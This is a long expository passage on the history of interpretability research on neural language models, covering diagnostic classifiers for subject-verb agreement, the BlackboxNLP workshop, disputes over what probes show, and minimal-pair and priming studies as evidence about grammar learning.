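The second layer encodes grammatical number much more clearly than the first, and the hidden state and the memory encode it best. More surprisingly, the gates also encode it, though their job is to control the flow of information. The large difference between sentences the model gets right and those it gets wrong also suggests that the classifiers are picking up something relevant, since a pattern unrelated to the verb should be equally readable in both.

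Accuracy was highest at the subject and the verb and surprisingly lower in between, where the model still has to carry the subject's number. The model may store the number in a different form there, which a classifier trained on all positions at once would decode poorly. To test this, the researchers borrowed the temporal generalisation matrix from neuroscience. They chose sentences with the same layout (the subject, five words, then the verb, with an attractor three words after the subject), trained a separate classifier for each position, and tested each one at every other position too. If the model always stores the number in the same way, a classifier trained at the subject should also work three words later.

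The classifiers trained at the subject and at the verb worked poorly at other positions, while those trained on the words in between worked well at one another's positions. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the model has at least two codes for number, a "surface" code around the subject and a more stable "deep" code that carries number to the verb. The classifier trained one word after the attractor worked best across all the positions. At that position, a classifier trained on the second layer's memory also predicted number from its hidden state with 85 percent accuracy, and one trained on the hidden state predicted it from the memory with 89 percent accuracy. The memory and the hidden state are bound to be similar, because an LSTM computes its hidden state from its memory.

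For the sentences that the model got wrong, the matrix showed that accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. The model had apparently stored the number badly from the start. After the attractor, accuracy fell below 50 percent, and the researchers took this to mean that the memory no longer held any information about number. But a classifier that chooses between two options and is mostly wrong is usually predicting the opposite number, which in these sentences is the attractor's. It seems more likely that the attractor's number had replaced the subject's.

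### Correcting the hidden state

Up to this point the study had the same weakness as the Tilburg experiments and other early uses of diagnostic classifiers. For example, *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg, 2018) used them on a network that had to predict the number marking of Basque verbs, which agree with up to three nouns, and tentatively concluded that the network relied on local shortcuts. Such results are much more convincing if changing the information a classifier detects also changes what the network does.

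Giulianelli and colleagues made such a change at the subject, where the errors seemed to begin. They let the model read up to and including the subject and then stopped it. A diagnostic classifier predicted the number of the verb from the hidden state, and the researchers compared the prediction with the correct answer. They then moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that would reduce the classifier's error E:

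h_new = h − η × ∂E/∂h, with η = 0.5

They describe this step in words and don't spell out E. For a probe of the usual kind, let p be the probability that it gives to "plural", and let y be 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. With the standard error measure, the correction becomes

h_new = h + 0.5 × (y − p) × w

where w is the probe's own list of weights. Suppose that the subject is plural but the classifier gives "plural" a probability of only 0.3. The correction then adds 0.35 × w to the hidden state. If the probability is already 0.95, it adds just 0.025 × w, so a state that was right to begin with hardly changes.

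The researchers corrected the memory in the same way, in both layers. The model then processed the rest of the sentence without further correction.

| Test sentences | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 41 real sentences | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| 369 nonsense sentences | 70.7% | 75.6% |

One of their examples begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Without the correction, the model gave "suggest" a slightly higher log probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75). With it, "suggest" fell to −6.44 and "suggests" rose to −5.69. The correction changed which verb form was more likely but barely affected the words in between, whose log probabilities moved by less than 0.03.

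The researchers had adjusted the state at the subject so that the classifiers would read the number more accurately there. The improvement lasted through later words and also appeared in the gates, which the researchers had not adjusted, because the model had carried the corrected number forward.

If the classifier had instead found a pattern that correlates with plural subjects but plays no part in choosing the verb, moving the hidden state along w would have changed the classifier's prediction but not the verb. The improvement is therefore evidence that the model uses at least part of what the classifier reads. Philosophers who ask when a network represents something now draw the same distinction. The definition in *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that a pattern of activations carries the information and, roughly, that the system uses it.

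Given the sizes of the two sets, the gains come to only three more real sentences and 18 more nonsense ones. Giulianelli and colleagues report no comparison with an equally large change in a random direction, and they never tested whether pushing the state towards the wrong number would cause more mistakes. Either would have made the case stronger. Although the paper presents the method as a way to improve language models, the correction requires knowing the right answer in advance. The experiment is good, but nobody could use the method to fix a model that is writing new text.

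Most of the errors also remained after the correction. They fell from nine to six on the real sentences and from 108 to 90 on the nonsense sentences. If every error came from a badly stored subject, a good correction at the subject should have removed far more of them. The step may have been too small, or w may only partly overlap with the direction that the model uses. The attractors may also cause errors of their own later in the sentence. Diagnostic classifiers could show where the number was stored, but not how the LSTM kept it there. Hupkes and others later looked for that mechanism in individual units of the same model.

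## The BlackboxNLP workshop and the dispute over what probes show, 2018 to 2026

Giulianelli and colleagues presented their work on subjects and verbs at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, in Brussels on 1 November 2018. The workshop's name combines the abbreviation for natural language processing with a description of the neural network as a black box. Its three organisers were Chrupała and Alishahi of Tilburg and Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University in the United States. The workshop gave the field a regular meeting place, but researchers soon began to criticise its most common method, the probe.

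### The first workshop

In *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*, Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi (2018) explain that neural networks had made language systems more accurate but harder to understand. They wanted the workshop to bring together people from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience who were trying to look inside these networks. They received 76 submissions, more than they had expected, and scheduled a day of three invited talks, eight shorter talks and 47 posters. More than 600 people at EMNLP, the host conference, signed up for the workshop.

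Zuidema, Fokkens and Bisazza (then at Leiden) helped to review the submissions, as did Marie-Francine Moens of KU Leuven. In their report on the day, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, distinguish four kinds of approach:

- Some researchers changed the input and measured the effect, often with purpose-built test sets. Pia Sommerauer and Fokkens built one to find out which properties of things, such as being dangerous, a network's word representations capture.
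- Others tried to decode information from hidden states, usually with a probe.
- A third approach was to make the network or its output easier to explain. Daelemans and two colleagues, for example, derived if-then-else rules that approximate a trained classifier's decisions.
- The last was to train networks on simplified or formal languages, as the Amsterdam group had done with sums. Two groups used strings of matching brackets, and their networks did poorly on strings longer than those in training.

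The organisers worried that nobody agreed on how to evaluate these methods. Some submissions only checked whether the results looked sensible. Others asked people to judge explanations, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The organisers called for common benchmarks and for shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same problem and their results are compared.

### From Brussels to Budapest

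The workshop has taken place every year since, nearly always alongside EMNLP. The 2025 edition in Suzhou, China, drew 99 submissions, 30 percent more than in 2018 (BlackboxNLP, 2025). Interest in the subject has grown much more than that, so much of the newer work probably goes to other venues.

None of the three founders was still an organiser by then. The team of seven included Hosein Mohebbi from Tilburg and Gabriele Sarti from Groningen. Both stayed on for the 2026 edition in Budapest, but their affiliations had changed. The call for papers (BlackboxNLP, 2026) lists Sarti at Northeastern University in the United States, and Mohebbi at the University of Amsterdam and the company Whispp.

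In 2025 the workshop ran a shared task of the kind its founders had wanted. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tracks. In the first, teams had to find circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for most of its behaviour on a given task. One such task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Teams ranked or selected the network's components and connections, and the organisers tested circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the network.

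To test a circuit C, they kept it intact and gave everything outside it the values it would have had for a different input, one with a different right answer. They then measured how strongly the network still preferred the original answer. If m is the strength of that preference, N the whole network and ∅ an empty circuit, the faithfulness of C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the whole network scores "Mary" 3 points above "John". When the organisers replace everything, it scores "John" 3 points above "Mary", and when they replace everything except the circuit, it scores "Mary" 1.5 points above "John". Then f is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so the circuit accounts for three quarters of the 6-point difference between the whole network and the fully replaced one.

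In the second track, teams had to find where a network holds a particular variable, such as whether to carry a 1 when adding two numbers. They supplied a function that converts a hidden state into a new list of numbers, and specified which entries hold the variable. The organisers copied those entries from the network's run on a sum with a carry, such as 12 + 9, into its run on a sum without one, such as 12 + 7. If the entries hold the carry, the network's answer to 12 + 7 should change from 19 to 29.

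Only four teams took part, submitting ten methods in total. In the circuit track, averaging the scores of several existing methods worked well, as did discarding connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. No method was best overall, because the ranking depended on the metric.

### Probes that memorise

In a paper at the 2018 workshop, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman exposed a problem with probes. They probed LSTMs with random weights, which had learned nothing, and could still identify parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) with quite high accuracy. Even random hidden states carry traces of the input words, so a probe given enough labelled examples can learn for itself that "dog" is a noun. Alishahi and colleagues warned in their report that the probe might be doing the learning.

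Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked at Stanford with ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and with the 45 part-of-speech tags of a standard collection of English text. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, and the word kept it in every sentence. If "dog" drew "adverb", it was always an adverb. Nothing about English links "dog" to "adverb", so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. They then compared the two accuracies:

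selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but it can memorise random tags for most words. Its 97.3 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Many researchers used probes of about this size at the time. They often constrained them with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but dropout didn't reliably make the probes more selective.

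The larger probe also made mistakes in company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", where it often labelled "Systems" as a plural name instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe found signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself, in which case the category "plural name" came from the probe.

Selectivity also differed much more than accuracy between a trained and an untrained network. A linear part-of-speech probe reached 96.6 percent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained LSTM that received the same word representations, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe could get by on the untrained network by recognising words, but had to rely on something ELMo had learned when applied to the trained one.

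Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but do not accept random tags as the right comparison. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas in a control task it always has the same tag. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes it quite unlike a real linguistic task.

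*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that representations contain nothing about the control task. Its probing method reached 74.48 percent on random tags, so it looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because a word's random tag depends only on which word it is, and hidden states contain that information. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is powerful or that the layer makes words easy to recognise.

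### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov of Amsterdam kept the probe but scored it by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels.

Alice has the hidden states and their labels, and Bob has only the hidden states. If they share a probe that gives the right label a probability p, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.2 bits when p is 0.87. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to get one.

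With the "online code", they train it along the way. Alice sends a first small block of labels without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to send the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The code length is

L = t₁ × log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

Here K is the number of possible labels, the blocks end at t₁, t₂ and so on, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and the sum covers every block after the first.

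Suppose that Alice has 800 nouns to label as singular or plural, and that two language models, A and B, provide the hidden states:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has seen | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201 to 400 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401 to 800 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.3 | 120 |
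| All 800 | | | 180 | | 430 |

After training on all 800 labels, both probes might classify 97 percent of new nouns correctly. Accuracy would then be the same for A and B, but B needs more than twice as many bits. In A, number may lie along a single direction that the probe finds almost at once, whereas in B the probe has to learn many special cases.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 represents each word without its context. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

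| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, which would make little sense if accuracy measured what the layer encodes. The code for the random tags was still much longer than the code for the real ones. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe sizes on layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the code for the random tags was never shorter.

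Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Retraining the probe from a different random start could change which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but their code lengths remained clearly different. A second kind of code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe, gave similar results and also pruned unneeded units. Probes for real tags kept 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer, while probes for random tags kept 137 to 481.

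The method also separated trained from untrained networks better than accuracy did. For parts of speech in another dataset, accuracy on the first layer was 97.8 percent with ELMo and 95.7 percent with a version that had random weights above layer 0, while the online code took 192,000 bits for ELMo and 294,000 for the random version. One exception among the seven tasks was deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, where the second kind of code was slightly shorter for the untrained second layer than for the trained one.

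Code length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. Hewitt and Liang's probes were more selective on layer 2, but the code for real part-of-speech tags is shorter on layer 1. Code length is the better measure of how easily a probe can extract parts of speech, because selectivity also rises when words are harder to recognise from a layer. But a probe with a short code may still mainly recognise words. Neither measure shows whether ELMo uses the information to predict anything.

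### Comparing similarities instead

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, avoids training a classifier. Researchers borrowed it from neuroscience, where the problem is to compare things as different as a brain scan and a computer model. They take many pairs of sentences, measure how similar the two sentences in each pair are according to the network, measure it again according to something else, and calculate the correlation:

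r = corr(sim_network(i, j), sim_other(i, j)) over the pairs i, j

The correlation is high if sentences with similar hidden states also have similar grammatical structures. For example, "The dog sleeps" and "The cat sleeps" might be similar in both respects, and "Near the door stood an old man" different from them in both. RSA in its basic form involves no training, so it can't memorise labels. Gelderloos and Chrupała had used much the same method in 2016 to compare their network's similarities between words with people's ratings.

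*Blackbox meets blackbox* (Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, 2019), which Zuidema co-wrote for the second workshop, applied representational similarity analysis (RSA) to language models and human brains. A probe needs labels, and brain scans have none that match a model's hidden states. RSA needs only the similarities between pieces of text, which can be computed from both hidden states and brain scans when the model and the person read the same text.

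Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to look for grammar. They measured the similarity between sentence structures with a tree kernel, which compares two tree diagrams by the fragments they share. They first checked the approach on arithmetic expressions, whose structure and meaning are known exactly, then applied it to English sentences.

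RSA also has weaknesses. It compares whole hidden states, so it can miss a property stored in a few entries out of a thousand. Two sets of similarities may also correlate because both depend on something else. Captions that sound alike often describe similar pictures, for example, so a network that represented only the pictures would still show some correlation with sound.

### Trained and untrained speech networks

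In 2020 Chrupała, Bertrand Higy and Alishahi compared probes and RSA as ways to test whether speech networks represent phonemes. Neither their own 2017 study nor the other probing studies they reviewed had tested an untrained network.

Chrupała and colleagues used three networks: a transformer that transcribes speech, a recurrent network that matches spoken captions to photographs, and a recurrent network of nearly the same design that transcribes speech. They examined each one after training and again with random weights. They also applied both methods at two scales. At the local scale, a probe identified the phoneme at a single moment, and RSA compared single moments. At the global scale, they averaged the hidden states over a whole utterance. The probe then predicted which phonemes occurred in it, and RSA compared the network's similarities with the similarity of the phoneme strings:

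sim(a, b) = 1 − (changes needed to turn a into b) / (length of the longer string)

"Cat" and "cap" have three phonemes each and differ in one, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

The local probe, the standard method and the basis for much of the 2017 study, did badly in this comparison. On the recurrent network for captions, it scored nearly as well with random weights as with trained ones. Anyone using only this probe would have concluded that training hardly affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes. At the global scale, both methods clearly separated trained from untrained networks, starting in the early recurrent layers. Local RSA found only weak correlations in any network.

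The researchers explain, plausibly, that a recurrent network mixes each moment of sound with what came just before it, even when its weights are random. A linear probe can use this context, and higher layers contain more of it. An untrained transformer mixes in every moment of the utterance at once, so its hidden states are close to noise and the probe gains nothing from higher layers. Averaging over an utterance removes the untrained recurrent network's advantage because its random values largely cancel out.

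They also checked whether the pictures could explain the RSA result for the caption network. They predicted the similarity of the phoneme strings from the similarity of the photographs alone, then added the similarity of the network's representations and measured how much the error fell. The error fell substantially for the top recurrent layers, so these layers represent sound as well as what the photographs show.

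Chrupała and colleagues tentatively recommended that researchers always run the same analysis on an untrained network, use more than one method, and add global methods to the usual local ones. The first recommendation is the most important and takes the least work. By that standard, the local probe's accuracy in the 2017 study can't show how much of the phoneme information came from training, though this doesn't make the study's findings wrong.

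### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use probes widely, and standard advice is now to compare them with a baseline, though researchers agree less on which one to use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's random tags to check whether a probe is just memorising each word's tag, such as "verb" for "walk". *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length.

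Control tasks also appear in AI safety research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for safety, recommends measuring selectivity and treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Given the objections of 2020 and 2022, this interpretation is too strong. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the probe may still have detected something that only correlates with the property.

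Many newer probes involve hardly any training. A researcher subtracts the average hidden state for one set of prompts from the average for a contrasting set and uses the difference as a direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies such probes, which have little capacity to memorise, and argues that work on them lacks the discipline that the older dispute produced. It compares its probes with both random labels and random directions.

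Intervening in the network, as Giulianelli and colleagues did, is still the better way to find out whether it uses some information. But the 2025 shared task showed that memorisation can become a problem again. The team in the second track used non-linear functions to find variables in the hidden states. In Llama-3.1, one such function changed the country the model associated with a city as intended in 70 percent of cases, averaged across layers, compared with 58 percent for the best existing method. When the variable was the carry in an addition problem, the function did no better, at 53 percent against 54. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough function may find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have, and compare this with the old problem of probes that learn the task themselves.

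For 2026 the workshop's organisers added a special track for papers that re-test well-known results. The accompanying *Reproducibility Challenge* (BlackboxNLP, 2026) notes that probes, feature attribution and even causal analysis can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The organisers asked for stronger baselines and tests on other models and languages, and said they would welcome negative results.

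## Language models as evidence about grammar and language learning, 2018 to 2026

Children learn which sentences their language allows, mostly without anyone teaching them the rules. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky have long argued that what children hear contains too little evidence for this, so people must be born with some knowledge of grammar. A neural language model starts with random numbers and no built-in grammar. If it learns a rule from text alone, the text must contain enough evidence for that rule, at least for one kind of learner.

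Even when a network appears to have learned a grammatical rule, children may not learn it in the same way. The network may have read far more than a child ever hears, and it may have learned a shortcut instead of the rule. Much of the Amsterdam work after 2018 tried to rule out such shortcuts. Researchers in Groningen later studied how much text a model needs, and what kind.

### How a minimal pair tests a model

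A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in one respect, such as "The letters from my aunt are late" and "The letters from my aunt is late". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Suppose it gives the first sentence a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the second 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Both are tiny because there are so many other possible sentences, but the first is five times as large, so the model passes. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing would score 50 percent. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, here ln 5 or about 1.6, measures how clearly the model separates the sentences.

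The test needs a pair of sentences because length and rare words lower a sentence's probability whether or not its grammar is right. Comparing the two sentences cancels out most of these effects. The test also avoids the dispute over probes because it doesn't need them.

The best-known collection, *BLiMP* (2019), has 67 types of English sentence pair with 1,000 examples of each, which a program generated from linguists' templates. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce sentences that vary little in structure and have implausible meanings. A high score on such sentences is weaker evidence of how a model handles the language children hear.

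### Where "any" can appear

English speakers accept "Bill did not buy any books" but not "Bill did buy any books". "Any" is a negative polarity item, a word that needs a negation or something similar before it. Questions also allow it, as do some uses of "every". Linguists have no complete theory of which contexts allow such words.

Jumelet and Hupkes (2018), in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, tested the same Wikipedia-trained LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues used to study subject-verb agreement. They took about 112,000 sentences from a collection of English books. In each sentence, "any", "anyone" or a similar word followed "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody". They then removed the negation, replaced "any" with "some", or did both.

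Removing a negation tends to make a real sentence less natural, even apart from its effect on "any". When Jumelet and Hupkes left "any" out of the comparison, the model still gave the original a higher probability 92.7 percent of the time. Comparing "any" with "some" in the same place is therefore more informative. Without the negation, the model gave "any" a higher probability than "some" in only 19.1 percent of cases, although the books had "any" in all these sentences.

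The preference weakened as the distance between the negation and "any" grew, and in 47.2 percent of the sentences that distance was just two positions. A model that had learned only that "any" often appears shortly after "not" would also have done well.

Jumelet and Hupkes therefore checked whether the model encoded how far a negation reaches. In "The man that died didn't have any relatives, but he died peacefully", the negation reaches as far as "relatives". A diagnostic classifier labelled each word as before, inside or after this stretch, or as the negation or "any" itself. It was right for 89.7 percent of words, compared with 72.5 percent for a classifier that received a simple combination of word vectors. An untrained LSTM would have been a better comparison, since it receives the words in order.

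### Two units that remember number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked in the same model for the mechanism that keeps track of a subject's number until the verb. Most of the team worked in Paris, and Hupkes worked in Amsterdam. They set the activation of each of the model's 1,300 units to zero, one unit at a time, and retested the model on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets the guy".

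Only two units consistently mattered when another noun stood in the way. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 percent:

| Subject | Other noun | Whole model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2% | – | – |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

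Unit 776 stores plural number and unit 988 stores singular number. During training, the LSTM learned to hold the number in memory with its gates. The input gate lets the number in at the subject and then closes. The forget gate stays near 1 until the verb, so a noun in between, such as "cars", can't overwrite the stored number.

These gates need a signal that the verb has arrived. Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict from the hidden states how many phrases were still open at each word, and examined the units with the largest weights. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, even with two other nouns and verbs in between, and then its activity drops sharply. It has exceptionally strong connections to both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates, so while it is active, they tend to keep the values they have stored.

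Unit 1150 can't be the only controller, because the model still did better than guessing without it when the researchers switched off 1,300 units one at a time. Switching off the whole group of syntax units reduced accuracy on most of the sentences with an intervening noun.

Ten further units hold the number of the most recent noun, which is enough to choose the right verb in "The boy greets the guy". These units may partly explain why Giulianelli and colleagues found more than one code for number. Giulianelli and colleagues traced many errors to the subject, but Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units nearly always held the correct number even when the model chose the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the ten short-range units interfered, though they did not test this.

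Lakretz and colleagues conclude that raw text and a general-purpose memory may be enough to learn some non-trivial grammar. Their case is strong for agreement in an LSTM, because they intervened in the network and explained how its parts work together.

### Singular and masculine as defaults

Besides the numbers it computes from the words, an LSTM adds constants that are the same for every input. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, wanted to know how much of a prediction comes from the subject and how much from these constants. They extended contextual decomposition, a method that splits each hidden state h into a part β that comes from a chosen phrase and a part γ that comes from everything else. The scores z for the next word then split in the same way:

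z = D·h + b = D·β + D·γ + b

Here D holds the output weights and b the output constants. The difficulty is to carry the split through the LSTM's own equations, because tanh(x + y) is not tanh(x) + tanh(y). The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. With two inputs, the share of x is

½ × [tanh(x) + tanh(x + y) − tanh(y)]

Multiplying a gate by the memory then produces many small products, some of which mix β, γ and the constants. The original method always assigned them in the same way. Jumelet and colleagues made the assignment adjustable, so they could work out what the model would predict from the subject alone or from the constants alone:

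| Subject | Other noun | Whole model | Subject alone | Constants alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% |

The constants nearly always favour a singular verb, so the model needs evidence only to choose a plural one. The plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular forms, so their frequency doesn't explain this default.

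The exact shares depend on how the analysis assigns credit. An earlier version put the constants first in every order, which gave them more credit. For the simplest singular sentences, accuracy without the constants was 7.7 percent in that version and 69.7 percent in the final one. The final version still shows a singular default, but its higher figure suggests that a singular subject also provides some evidence.

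Jumelet and colleagues found a similar default for gender, using sentences like "The father likes the woman, because he/she". The constants alone favoured "he" every time. When both people were unambiguously female, the whole model still favoured "she" in 98.8 percent of cases. When both had stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse and housekeeper, it favoured "he" in 84.6 percent. This time the default was also the more common word, with "he" occurring nearly four times as often as "she".

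### Nested sentences in networks and people

If so few units carry grammatical number over a distance, the model should fail when it has to store the number of two nouns at once. In "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid the farmer", for example, the model has to keep the plural of "sons" until "avoid" and, in between, the singular of "girl" until "loves".

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this in Italian. They used the existing Italian LSTM and trained 19 more with different random starts on the same 80 million words of Wikipedia. The sparse mechanism appeared again. Switching off two units was enough, on average, to reduce accuracy to chance when a singular noun followed a plural subject. Switching off more brought accuracy down to about 10 percent, so the damaged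 models nearly always chose the singular, which matches the default found with a different method in another language.

As predicted, the network usually got the outer verb right but did worse than chance on the inner one, because the number units were still storing the plural number of "sons" when "girl" arrived. When "loves" came right after "girl", the short-range units could help and the network did better than chance.

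Lakretz and colleagues then tested 61 psychology students in Milan. The students read 540 sentences, shown one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences contained a verb with the wrong number, and the researchers counted how often the students missed these errors.

Like the network, the students made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the two subjects differed in number, although the outer verb is always further from its subject. They also did poorly on the hard inner verb, but stayed slightly above chance (p = 0.028). A second prediction failed. Lengthening the inner part had increased the effect of the mismatch for the network, but did not significantly increase it for the students.

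The results are not strictly comparable, because the network chose between two verbs while the students had to spot a wrong one. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that networks and people may differ in degree, with networks handling one long-distance link at a time and people two. People could equally be using a different mechanism altogether, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

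### Priming

People who have just read "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" are more likely to say "The guest threw the pot to the lady" than "The guest threw the lady the pot". Psychologists call this structural priming. Since the sentences share hardly any words, the effect is evidence that people represent structure separately from words.

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, applied the test to transformers. The team, which included Zuidema, measured how much more probable a target sentence T becomes after a sentence with the same structure, X, than after one with the same content but another structure, Y:

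priming effect = log P(T | prime with X) − log P(T | prime with Y)

For example, T might be "The professor sent the tea to the band", and the primes might be "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". If T is twice as probable after the first prime as after the second, the effect is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers generated about 1.3 million pairs of prime and target. In the main set, primes and targets were unrelated in meaning and had almost no words in common.

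Of the models tested, only the two largest versions of GPT-2 showed priming for all four structures. In GPT-2 Large, the smaller of the two, the matching prime made the target more probable in 60.5 percent of cases for active sentences, 81.0 percent for passives, 65.4 percent for "sent the tea to the band" and 72.1 percent for "sent the band the tea". As in people, the effect was stronger after several primes in a row and weaker when other sentences came between prime and target.

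The priming effect also persisted when only one of the two sentences had a longer phrase, such as "a lady with a red bag", in place of a plain noun, so GPT-2 doesn't just copy a fixed sequence of word types. But when the prime was grammatical but meaningless, such as "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect became negative for two of the four structures, whereas such sentences still prime people. GPT-2 represents some structure, but its priming seems to depend more on meaning than priming in people does.

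### Dutch and a hundred other languages

English has little grammatical agreement and a great deal of text, so it is a poor basis for general claims about learning. In 2025, Michelle Suijkerbuijk and colleagues in Nijmegen and Amsterdam published BLiMP-NL, a set of Dutch sentence pairs covering 84 types of grammatical contrast. For each type, they wrote ten pairs by hand and had ChatGPT generate 90 more, which they checked. Dutch speakers rated 756 of the pairs on a seven-point scale, so researchers can compare models with these ratings as well as with grammar rules.

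Checking minimal pairs by hand is slow, and *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines what happens when language models do it instead. Among the Dutch pairs that human ratings supported, those flagged by the checking models were 13.4 points harder for the tested models than those the checking models accepted. Model-based checking can therefore discard good pairs because they are difficult. On BLiMP-NL, however, the average score was practically the same whether models or people filtered the pairs.

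Jumelet and Bisazza in Groningen and two colleagues in Uppsala built *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), a set of 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages. A program made nearly all the pairs by taking real sentences whose grammar linguists had already annotated, finding the subject and verb, and replacing the verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender.

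The program first has to confirm that the form it treats as wrong is ungrammatical. In Dutch, plural subjects that precede the verb take a plural verb 98.9 percent of the time, but in Turkish they do so only 16.1 percent of the time, because Turkish speakers may use the singular. The program discards such cases, since a model would otherwise lose points for correct Turkish.

The team tested 42 large language models. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion tied for the highest average accuracy, at 90.2 percent. Llama scored 97.8 percent on the languages with the most text on the web and 81.1 percent on those with the least. The further training that turns a model into a chatbot lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

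The Goldfish models, small models each trained on at most a gigabyte of text in one language, were significantly better at agreement than the 8-billion-parameter Llama in 39 of 70 languages and worse in only seven. A learner evidently doesn't need a huge network or the whole web to learn agreement. Jumelet and colleagues could not tell whether the large models did worse because they were trained on too little text in these languages or because they had to fit all of them into one network.

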